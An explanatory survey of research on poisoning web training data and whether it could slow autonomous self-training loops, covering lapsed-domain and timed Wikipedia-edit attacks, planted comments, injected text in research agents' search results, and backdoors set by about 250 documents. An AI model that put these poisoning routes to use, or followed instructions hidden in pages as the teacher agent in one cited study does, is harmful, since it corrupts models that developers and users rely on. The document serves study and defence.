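# Untrusted web data as a brake on autonomous self-training loops

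## What self-training loops are and why poisoned data might slow them

A self-training loop is a cycle in which an AI system collects or generates data, selects some of it, trains a new version of its model on that selection, tests the result and starts again. These loops feature heavily in forecasts of fast AI progress because each round needs little human labour and a better model may produce better data for the next. Many of them use data from the open web, either directly or through a model that learned from it. Since anyone can publish on the web, an attacker can plant text there in the hope that a model will learn from it, which security researchers call data poisoning. If poisoning is easy and its effects are hard to reverse, it might act as a brake, because developers would have to stop their loops, slow them down to check the data, or keep them away from the web.

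### How a model learns

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and much larger stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, much of it from the web. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. Developers show it worked examples to imitate, reward the outputs that people prefer, or use a verifiable reward, which is a training signal from an automatic check such as a proof checker or a software test.

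Mistakes in the first stage, pretraining, take the most work to fix. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that web-scale pretraining sets are the hardest to vet, and that removing a poison's effect may require retraining from scratch.

Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or rewritten. Developers adopted it partly because human examples are slow and costly to produce. It only partly reduces their reliance on the web, because the model that writes it was trained mostly on web pages, and some synthetic data is web text reworded.

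### One round of the loop

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, set two requirements for self-improvement. First, once the process is running, no human labels or corrects the data, though other models and automatic graders may. Second, each round must feed into the next, so a single batch of synthetic data does not count. Most of the research they survey automates individual stages, but they expect the field to move toward running the whole cycle unattended.

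A round of self-training begins with getting data, which can come from three places. One is the open web, which a model can search and filter. The crawler Craw4LLM, for example, scores links by how useful the pages are likely to be for pretraining, and it reached over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection after fetching 21% of the pages. Another source is the model's own output: it writes problems, solutions or instructions and learns from the better ones. The third is an environment with automatic checks, where the model runs code or calls a tool and records what happened. An attacker who can only publish web pages can affect web data directly, but can affect the model's own output only through what the model has already learned. Such an attacker has little influence over loops built on automatic checks unless the tasks themselves come from the web.

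The next step is selection, which *AutoData* (2026) automates to a large extent. An agent (a model equipped to take actions, here writing programs) proposes a rule for choosing documents. A small stand-in model trains on the documents the rule picks, and the agent receives that model's score on a held-out test, along with a summary of earlier attempts. The agent then proposes another rule. A procedure like this favours whatever raises the score, so it won't necessarily remove a poisoned document that doesn't affect the score.

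Each round ends with training and testing a new model. If the new model does better, it replaces the old one. If it does worse, a person or an automatic rule discards it. Rounds vary greatly in length. Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, uses its users' interactions to train its coding model and produces a new version every five hours. A loop that included full pretraining would take weeks or months per round, which leaves much more time for someone to inspect the data.

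The loops described so far change the model's weights. A self-modifying agent improves by changing its own code, tools, stored skills or memory, and its weights may stay the same. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent could add an instruction telling itself to run the tests first, or it could change the rule that selects its training examples so that later models see more corrected cases of this mistake. The instruction changes how the agent works from then on, whereas the selection rule changes what every later model learns and is harder to spot in the agent's current behavior.

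The two kinds of change also differ in how they can be undone. A person can read a bad instruction and delete it, but weight changes cannot be rolled back precisely, as *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes. A developer can restore an earlier saved copy of the model, but loses everything else it has learned since.

### Poison, backdoors and plain bad data

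In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls any attack during the training stage "poisoning". Data poisoning, the type that matters for the web, means placing data in a training set to change what the trained model does.

Some poisons install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. In the first published case, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to give the false label to any image with the patch. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase. A tester who does not know the trigger may not detect the backdoor.

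The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended. If 150 of 200 prompts containing the trigger produce the intended output, the rate is 75%. This rate means little without a clean model's rate for comparison, because a clean model may sometimes produce the same output. Attacks without a trigger need a different measure. Graf and colleagues tried to bias models toward one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, and checked which name the model gave a higher probability as the completion. On their scale, 100% means fully biased toward the attacker's choice and 0% means fully biased toward the rival, so an unbiased model would score around 50%.

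A bigger difference is whether an attack targets one behaviour or tries to make the model worse at everything. NIST calls general degradation an "availability" attack and puts targeted and backdoor attacks under "integrity", but not everyone uses the terms this way. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses "availability" for crawler tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless maze of generated pages. It puts Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate errors, under "integrity". Yet Futurism reported that Poison Fountain aims to sabotage AI models across the board, which is much closer to NIST's meaning of "availability". The plain terms "targeted attack" and "general degradation" are less likely to cause confusion.

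Web data can also be bad without an attacker. The web contains many errors, a lot of spam, and a growing amount of text written by models. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* describes the worry that successive models trained on such text will produce steadily worse output. A self-training loop can also generate its own bad data. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model as it was repeatedly trained on answers it had marked as correct. Its average score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further rounds helped little or made it worse, probably because wrong answers had accumulated among those marked correct.

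Nobody poisoned that model, so a stalled loop is not by itself evidence that poisoning works. Poisoned data differs from noise because an attacker repeats one message and can rework it until it gets past the filters. Many filters and public studies deal with noise, and success against noise may not carry over to poisoning.

### The brake as a chain of conditions

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a loose movement, part of which hopes that unreliable models will discourage companies from building larger ones. It adds that developers' filtering makes this hard. The movement looks small for now. Zhang and colleagues found that data poisoning made up only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions people discussed or reported in Reddit communities devoted to fighting over AI. In the community built around Poison Fountain, the project's developer had written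 more than half the posts. Poisoned data might slow self-training loops even without activists, because a criminal group or a hostile state could publish the same sort of text more quietly.

For planted text to hold back a loop through its effect on the model, several things have to go right for the attacker:

1. The text enters the training data. The chance of this is the inclusion probability. Graf and colleagues estimate it by multiplying three others: that outsiders can add text to the page at all, that the crawler's output contains the text, and that filtering leaves it in. If the inclusion probability is p, an attacker who wants n documents in the corpus must try about n/p pages. A small p raises the price without closing the route.

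2. The text changes the model. This may not take much: Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters.

3. The change survives later training. Poison from the pretraining stage has to come through post-training, which uses other data and pushes the model toward other behaviour.

4. The change persists across rounds. The carry-over rate is the fraction of a poison's content that passes from one round into the next round's training data. At a constant rate of one half, about 3% of a single dose is left after five rounds.

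An attacker who keeps publishing poisoned data does not need much of it to persist from one round to the next. If each round adds the same amount of poisoned data and carries over half of what was there before, the total levels off at twice the amount added per round. It would keep growing only if something else amplified it, such as a selection step that keeps poisoned examples more often than clean ones.

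The remaining condition for a slowdown is that the defences fail or cost too much, or that the operators refuse to accept the risk. Refusal can be enough without the other conditions, since an operator who believes an attack is likely may cut the loop off from the web even if nobody has ever poisoned any data. But a developer who isn't worried about the risk will keep going even if every technical condition is met, as long as the model still performs.

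A model with a backdoor can write code, grade data and pass its tests about as well as a clean one. The backdoor is a serious security problem, but it doesn't slow the loop until somebody finds it or starts to worry about one. Poisoning that degrades the model's general performance does slow the loop directly, but it is easier to notice. NIST says that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it, while calling targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". Since a self-training loop tests its model every round anyway, a developer whose model becomes plainly worse should be able to discard that round, clean the data and resume the loop.

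Lin and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this will always work. In many loops the model helps choose its own training data. A poisoned memory could corrupt the signal used to choose that data, which would make the next model worse at recognising poison and let more in. This can happen only if the test depends on what it is testing. A fixed outside test that the loop cannot alter prevents it for whatever the test covers.

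### Stopping, slowing and confining

"Poisoning is a brake" can mean that the loop stops, that it runs more slowly because of checks, or that it continues only on trusted data. Each claim requires a very different number of links in the chain to hold.

Poisoned web data could stop self-training loops entirely only if nearly all of several conditions held. The poison would have to get in round after round, damage the abilities the loop relies on, and escape both filters and tests. Going back to an earlier copy of the model would have to fail because the next data collection would be just as contaminated, and there would have to be too little clean data to continue without the web. Developers could also stop the loops by refusing to run them. This requires none of those conditions, but every developer would have to refuse, since each refusal stops only that developer's loop.

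Poisoned data could slow a self-training loop even if no attack succeeds or is ever attempted, as long as planted text could plausibly get in and do harm, and operators care enough to check for it. How much these checks would slow the loop is an open question, but a related debate about data shortages helps. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from Transformer, a publication that covers AI, presents a shortage of data as a possible drag on recursive self-improvement, and perhaps a welcome one. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, accepts the drag but argues that progress still accelerates if every step is slowed by the same proportion. For example, if successive rounds would have taken 10, 8 and 6.4 weeks, making each one 50% longer gives 15, 12 and 9.6 weeks, and each round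 is still a fifth shorter than the one before.

Forethought's argument is about missing data rather than hostile data, and it carries over only to checks that get faster as the rounds do. A human audit that always takes two weeks adds a fifth to a ten-week round, but it takes up most of the schedule as the rest of the round gets shorter, and no round can finish in under two weeks. If a loop turns over every five hours, even a two-day audit would make each cycle about ten times as long. Operators could start the next round before the audit is done, and many probably would, but they would then risk throwing away several rounds instead of one.

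Operators will confine a loop to trusted data only if they judge the open web too risky, can tell trusted data from the rest, and have enough of it. To tell them apart, they need data provenance, a record of where data came from, who handled it and whether it has changed. Whether there is enough trusted data depends on the subject. Yu and colleagues found that research on self-play, in which a model sets itself tasks and learns from its attempts, clusters in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer. A loop confined to those areas might lose very little. A loop meant to keep up with the news or newly released software, or to learn about obscure places, would lose its only source, so confining it would be close to slowing or stopping it. Confinement also does not remove poison that a model had already picked up from the web.

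## How planted web text reaches a training set

In most early research on data poisoning, researchers assumed that the attacker could change the training set and asked how much harm would follow. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get anything into a real training set. They found two ways, both of which rely on the fact that a web page can become harmful after somebody checks it and before somebody copies it.

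### Lapsed domains and timed edits

Many image datasets list web addresses instead of including the pictures, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-400M, for instance, pairs about 400 million addresses with captions, and developers have to download the pictures themselves. What they download may differ from what the maintainers saw when they built the list. Owners often let domain names lapse, and whoever buys a lapsed name controls what every address on it returns. A developer is unlikely to notice a changed picture unless the list includes a digital fingerprint of the original, and in 2023 hardly any lists did.

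Carlini and colleagues found that lapsed domains accounted for 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, and that an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control at least 0.01% of the images for $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some of its domains had already lapsed by the day of its release. An attacker could then have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. To check that people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought a few lapsed domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

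Replacing a very small share of the images was enough to change a model's output. On their own copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the result. The model gave the targeted picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. The researchers also looked for signs of real attacks, such as domains where both the owner and the images had changed. The worst they found in the two datasets they examined was a domain squatter serving adverts.

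Wikipedia is vulnerable to a different attack, in which someone edits an article just before it is copied. The site publishes a full copy at regular intervals for developers, who aren't allowed to crawl the live pages. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if an article is copied before they do, the vandalised version stays in that copy permanently. Articles are copied in a steady order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about half an hour, when a given article would be copied. About a third of reversions take longer than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the documents in a copy of the English Wikipedia.

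That estimate counts articles regardless of length and ignores rate limits and bans, which the researchers say would probably keep a mass campaign well below 6.5%. They made no edits and used only public records. A few chosen articles are a more realistic target, and smaller editions are often easier to attack. Of the 35 other languages the researchers checked, 22 were more exposed than English, with a worst case of 25.3%.

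The effect of altering Wikipedia text depends on Wikipedia's share of the training data. BERT, an early language model, got more than 75% of its training words from English Wikipedia. In Dolma 3, a large open corpus for training newer models, Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of documents, so altering 6.5% of it would affect about four in every 100,000 documents. Nearly everything else in Dolma 3 comes from ordinary web pages, and earlier studies had not followed planted text through the extraction and filtering of those pages.

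### From comment box to corpus

Graf and colleagues traced how planted web text reaches a training set, in an analysis they call HALFLIFE. They used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3. Each monthly release holds roughly two billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Graf and colleagues focused on public comments, which let a stranger put text on many sites without owning any.

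HALFLIFE estimates the inclusion probability by multiplying three rates. The first is the share of pages that accept outside text. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages for signs of a comment system and found one on 3.4%. The second is how often a crawler's output would contain a planted comment. They took pages that already had comments, replaced the comments with question-and-answer pairs of about 37 words, and ran software that extracts each page's main text. The planted text remained 71.9% of the time. The third is the share of pages that pass Dolma 3's filters, which remove pages that break simple rules on things such as length and repetition, aren't in English, or score too low on a quality classifier. Of the pages they tested, 5.5% passed. The product of the three rates is about 0.0013, or 0.13%.

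Suppose an attacker wants 250 documents in the corpus, the number that sufficed for a backdoor in earlier experiments. At a success rate of 0.0013, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, and the number remaining falls as follows.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker tries a page | – | 190,000 |
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,600 |
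| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

An attacker trying 190,000 pages would need to post only about 6,500 comments, because most of those pages have nowhere to post and skipping them takes almost no effort. Graf and colleagues consider this sort of volume well within reach of automated commenting, and it probably is. They also note that 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. But to reach that share, an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl and post something like 68 million comments, assuming two billion pages.

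The filters removed most of the planted text because they rejected most pages, doctored or not. Of the doctored pages, 5.5% passed, not much less than the 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filters score a page as a whole, and a short comment hardly changes the score. In a further test, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but survival did not improve significantly. Both results suggest that a comment's survival depends mainly on the page around it. If so, an attacker who posts only on the kind of page that filters keep could manage with far fewer than 6,500 comments.

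Other parts of the estimate make the attack look easier than it is. In the researchers' breakdown by platform, only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers tested posting only on private copies of WordPress, the most common platform, with default settings that allow anonymous comments. Real sites often have spam filters and moderators, and a comment has to stay up until the crawler visits. If nine in ten comments disappeared before then, the attacker would need to post 65,000 instead of 6,500.

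The estimate also relies on a single open filtering pipeline and uses Common Crawl as a stand-in for large AI companies' own crawlers, which may differ in reach, frequency and filtering. Some developers also have a model rewrite the web text, which in the researchers' tests destroyed some kinds of planted text and left others mostly intact. So 0.13% is a reasonable rough figure for models trained on open English corpora, but little more than a guess for the leading companies' models.

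Adverts, by contrast, failed completely as a route. An advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of strangers' pages, but the advert's text doesn't reach the archive, so buying more adverts doesn't help. The page contains an empty slot and a script that fills it when a browser loads the page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts. Among more than a million advert slots in the archive, Graf and colleagues found no text adverts. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser that ran the scripts, most of the adverts appeared, but inside sealed frames whose contents a crawler can't read as part of the page. The little text outside the frames was Google's own filler and stray code.

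A real propaganda operation seems to have hit the same obstacle by accident. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that republish state media under other names, built many of its sites so that a script loads the article. DFRLab checked several of these pages in Common Crawl and found no article text in any of them.

### When an agent picks the pages

Instead of using a bulk crawl, a self-training loop might send an agent to search for the pages it needs. Planted text could then get in only if a search returned its page, but if many searches returned that page, its chance could be far higher than 0.13%.

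Nobody seems to have published an inclusion probability for this case. The closest measurement is for agents that search the web to write reports. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran three open-source research agents on 176 questions in 11 topics, such as investment advice and antivirus software. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users supply the content, like Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube, and the agents retrieved the same few pages repeatedly. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions on one topic.

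The researchers then added a short promotional text, in some cases only 13 words, to one of these recurring pages. They edited the search results before the agent received them, leaving the live web unchanged. The agent received the altered text in 57–76% of runs. When it did, the finished report mentioned the promoted product 38–51% of the time. The attacker needed to know which pages tend to come up on the topic, but not the user's question or the agent's search terms.

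The 57% and 0.13% figures were measured differently, so they don't show that agents are hundreds of times more exposed than bulk crawls. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov chose their page because it kept coming up, whereas HALFLIFE doesn't select pages that way. They also measured what went into a report, and a loop that trains on such material would still discard some of it. An attacker without access to a popular page also has a harder time. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who doesn't control any government or university site or any part of Wikipedia, and who can't change how the search engine ranks pages.

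Still, search narrows the web to a short list of pages, some of which anyone can edit. A page yields roughly one training document after a bulk crawl and the removal of duplicates, but an agent may retrieve the same page for hundreds of different tasks. If a loop runs 1,000 research tasks on one topic, keeps a tenth of the transcripts for training, and retrieves a particular page in 57% of the tasks, a single comment on that page would end up in about 57 training examples. Five such comments would pass 250, although it is an open question whether 250 examples built around five comments would affect a model as much as 250 separate documents.

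Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, study a set-up closer to an actual training loop. A strong "teacher" agent carries out tasks on websites and with software tools, and a smaller model trains on records of the teacher's actions. The attacker has no access to those records but hides instructions on a page or in a tool's output. These lead the teacher to take a harmful action, and the record of that action goes into the training set with the others. Training on this set gives the smaller model a backdoor.

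Boisvert and colleagues show that planted text can travel from a web page into an agent's training data without anyone breaking into a system. Their results don't show how often this would happen, because they chose the share of tampered records themselves, at 5% in one setting (200 of 4,000) and 2.3% in the other (1,242 of 54,000). An agent browsing the open web would probably meet a much smaller share, but it could meet a larger one on a narrow topic that somebody has deliberately flooded with planted text.

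### Who is trying

Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, is the most open about its aims. An anonymous member told The Register that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. Futurism reported that it depends on sympathetic site owners, who hide its links in their pages for crawlers to follow. Because these owners cooperate, Poison Fountain doesn't have to search for pages that will accept its text, which is the step where most planted comments fail. The text still has to get past the filters, and there are no public figures on how many sites take part or how much of the material has reached a training set.

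A Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI reached 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members post false stories in the chatty, first-person style that AI companies value in Reddit data. Most followers of a group like this probably never post anything, so the follower count is a better measure of interest in the group than of how much its members post. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the community because its content is "clearly satire".

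Companies that sell products have a more lasting motive to plant text. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that peptide sellers were spamming a biohacking forum to influence what chatbots and AI search recommend. Marketers call this AI-engine optimisation. They are trying to influence search results and may not care about training data, but a crawler that copies the forum will also copy their posts.

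States have far more capacity than any of these groups. The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda, and DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to influence language models' output. Its sites provide machine-readable directories of their pages, which makes them easy to crawl. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

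### Training data or live search

Press reports on these campaigns often fail to distinguish between a model that learned from planted text and a chatbot that found the text by searching the web while it composed an answer. In the second case, the model's weights haven't changed, and the false answer goes away once the page is gone or the search tool blocks the site.

How quickly a chatbot repeats planted text is a good clue to whether the text came from training or live search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who put an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating technology journalists on a personal website, with the writer in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the title, this is almost certainly live search, since pretraining takes weeks or months. The Reddit community's best-known success also looks like live search. In June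 2026 its members got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to tell users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on whatever the search engine has just found, and the answer has since been corrected, although AdNews wrote that the model had "absorbed" the story.

The distinction offers a self-training loop less protection than it seems to. If the loop saves its agents' transcripts and trains on them, as in the experiments of Boisvert and colleagues, anything an agent finds by live search can enter the next round's training data. When a new round starts every few hours, there is little time for anyone to notice and remove a planted page before the next round.

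Evidence that a model was trained on planted text is harder to get. DFRLab looked for it by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with no post-training, the opening of a known article and letting it continue without web search. If the model reproduces the rest nearly word for word, its training data must have included the article or copies of it. The model reproduced a January 2023 piece this way from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which repeated a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that piece at least 17 times in 2023. The model also reproduced a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster that Glassbridge sites had carried. Press releases on those sites load without a script, unlike the articles.

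So propaganda has got into the training data of at least one major model, but neither text is a clear case of poisoning. RT published an ordinary article, presumably for human readers, and the Chinese broadcaster was advertising a documentary. The test can also miss many texts that were in the training data, because a model may learn from a text without being able to reproduce it. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, and DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have been trained on them too few times to memorise them.

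DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". For Pravda, the network that most clearly writes for machines, it has shown only that articles reached Common Crawl, not that they went on to enter a training set. The 40,000 archived articles are a tiny part of Common Crawl, but planted text doesn't have to be a large part to affect a model. If the articles passed Dolma 3's filters at the 7.2% rate of ordinary pages with comments, about 2,900 would get through. News-style text may pass at quite a different rate, and a developer could exclude every page on the network's domains by blocking them, which isn't possible with comments scattered over other people's sites. DFRLab could not test whether any model has learned from Pravda, because most of the network's articles appeared after December 2023, when the Llama model's training data ends, and few developers release untuned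 models of that size.

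## How many poisoned documents it takes and whether the effect lasts

To work, planted text has to change the model despite being a tiny part of its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, for at least one simple backdoor, success does not depend on the poison's share of the corpus. Researchers used to assume that it did, in which case the growth of training sets would protect developers, because an attacker would have to publish more and more text to keep up. The team came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, among others.

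### The 250-document result

The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of computing power. The smallest model was therefore trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers added versions with half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

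The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document had a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 text openings with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next, meaning how improbable the text was. If each token had a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Gibberish has a far higher perplexity than normal prose, and the researchers counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

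The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. According to charts in Anthropic's account of the study, when 500 poisoned documents were used, the backdoor formed at about the same point in models of all four sizes, between roughly a quarter and just over half of the way through training. By then each model had read about 125 to 275 of the poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text it had read.

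The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. Both models learned the backdoor, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times larger for the smaller model.

### Why a fixed count changes the threat

Earlier experiments often assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. With documents of this length, that would be about 7,000 documents for the smallest model here, 155,000 for the largest, and 6 million for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. If 250 documents are enough in every case, the attacker doesn't need more of them to poison a bigger corpus. A bigger corpus may even make the attack easier, since a crawl that covers more of the web offers more places to plant text.

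Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the extra clean text by learning more from each example. But dilution seems to matter little even when model size stays the same. The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents whether it was trained on half or double the usual amount of clean text.

Anthropic argues that the finding helps attackers less than it appears to, because the number of documents matters less to them than the difficulty of getting any particular one into a training set. That is true of someone who controls a single website. Someone who relies on comments on other people's pages has to work to place each document, since most attempts fail. For that attacker, whether the attack is feasible depends on whether it takes 250 documents or several million.

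### Other backdoors and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an unusual target because the model's output only has to break down. Souly and colleagues also tested poison that taught a model to switch from English to German after the trigger. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, resumed its pretraining from the halfway point, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the number of poisoned examples explained the result much better than the share did.

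The number of poisoned examples needed depended partly on how they were spread through training. Models learn in batches, adjusting their weights after each one. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because it has to make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. The point in training at which the poison appeared mattered less. Copies of the model that had completed 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of the 143,000 training steps each learned the German backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches. Those four batches held roughly 4,000 examples, many more than 250. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one gibberish backdoor with thinly scattered poison, and other behaviours or ways of spreading the poison can have quite different thresholds.

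The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also put a German backdoor into OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, again across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. According to a curve they fitted to these runs, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples.

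The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, had a much larger effect. At the highest rate tested, 20 poisoned examples were enough to pass 80%, and at a sixteenth of that rate, it took 90. A lower learning rate therefore gives some protection, though the model also learns less from each good example.

Companies tend to curate their fine-tuning sets, so an outsider usually can't write into them. A loop that trains on its own agents' web transcripts is an exception, and the 50 to 90 examples in the GPT-3.5 experiment are in the same range as the 57 that a single well-placed comment might reach in the previous section's example. But the experiment's examples all demonstrated the target behaviour cleanly, and the model may learn much less from a transcript in which an agent happens to read a comment.

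### Damage to general ability

Souly and colleagues tested a poisoned Pythia model on eight standard benchmarks, and its scores were within one percentage point of the clean model's. A backdoor like this would not directly slow a self-training loop. General degradation would slow it, and the share of training data that is poisoned does seem to matter for that kind of harm.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained poisoned models alongside clean ones with the same design and the same amount of training, then compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

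Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would cut the damage to a tenth if a were 1, and to a hundredth if a were 2. The researchers prove that a would normally be 2 if the model's optimum shifted smoothly as poison was added, but the exponents they measured were not whole numbers. They suggest that rare examples carry much of what a model learns, so a training process that limits the influence of extreme examples loses some of this information, while one that lets them in also lets in more poison.

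Both constants changed with model size and length of training, so the formula can't be used to predict the damage to a frontier model. But with any positive exponent, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less general harm as the corpus grows. The 250-document result is therefore little help to an attacker who wants to stall a loop by making its models worse, because that attacker still needs more poisoned documents for a larger corpus.

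### Clean training wears a backdoor down slowly

After poisoning Pythia, Souly and colleagues continued its pretraining on clean data only. The German backdoor weakened over the next 1,700 or more steps but did not disappear quickly. Backdoors that had all worked almost every time faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been spread, but with only three cases, the researchers drew no general rule. In one run, they inserted five poisoned batches near the end of a 143,000-step schedule. The backdoor's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 clean steps reduces it only about as much as going from 10 to 100.

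Clean training also made this backdoor harder to find by trying out odd phrases. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon removed most of these mistaken responses, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

In fine-tuning, clean data weakened the backdoor more effectively. When the researchers trained Llama on all the poisoned examples first and then on clean ones, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero within 100,000 clean examples.

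None of this shows whether the original 250-document backdoors would survive realistic post-training, because Souly and colleagues did not put those models through it. They added their harmful-compliance backdoor during fine-tuning, so they did not show that poisoned pretraining data can install a harmful behaviour. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, is also small next to frontier models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex behaviour such as stealing data.

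### Post-training that opposes the poison

Post-training seems best at removing a poison when it trains against the behaviour the attacker planted. In a small test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their German-switching models on questions in German with answers in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate below 30%. For Pythia, the training brought it almost to zero. This is a favourable case because the researchers knew the unwanted behaviour was answering in German and chose training data to counter it. A developer can do the same for behaviours it already trains against, such as helping with weapons, but not for one it hasn't thought of.

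*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), the earliest full test of pretraining poison, reports a similar result. The team pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on examples of helpful and safe answers, followed by preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. One of their four attacks tried to make the models obey harmful requests after a trigger. After the additional training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. The trigger still had an effect, but it mostly made the output incoherent, possibly because the models were too weak to learn the intended behaviour.

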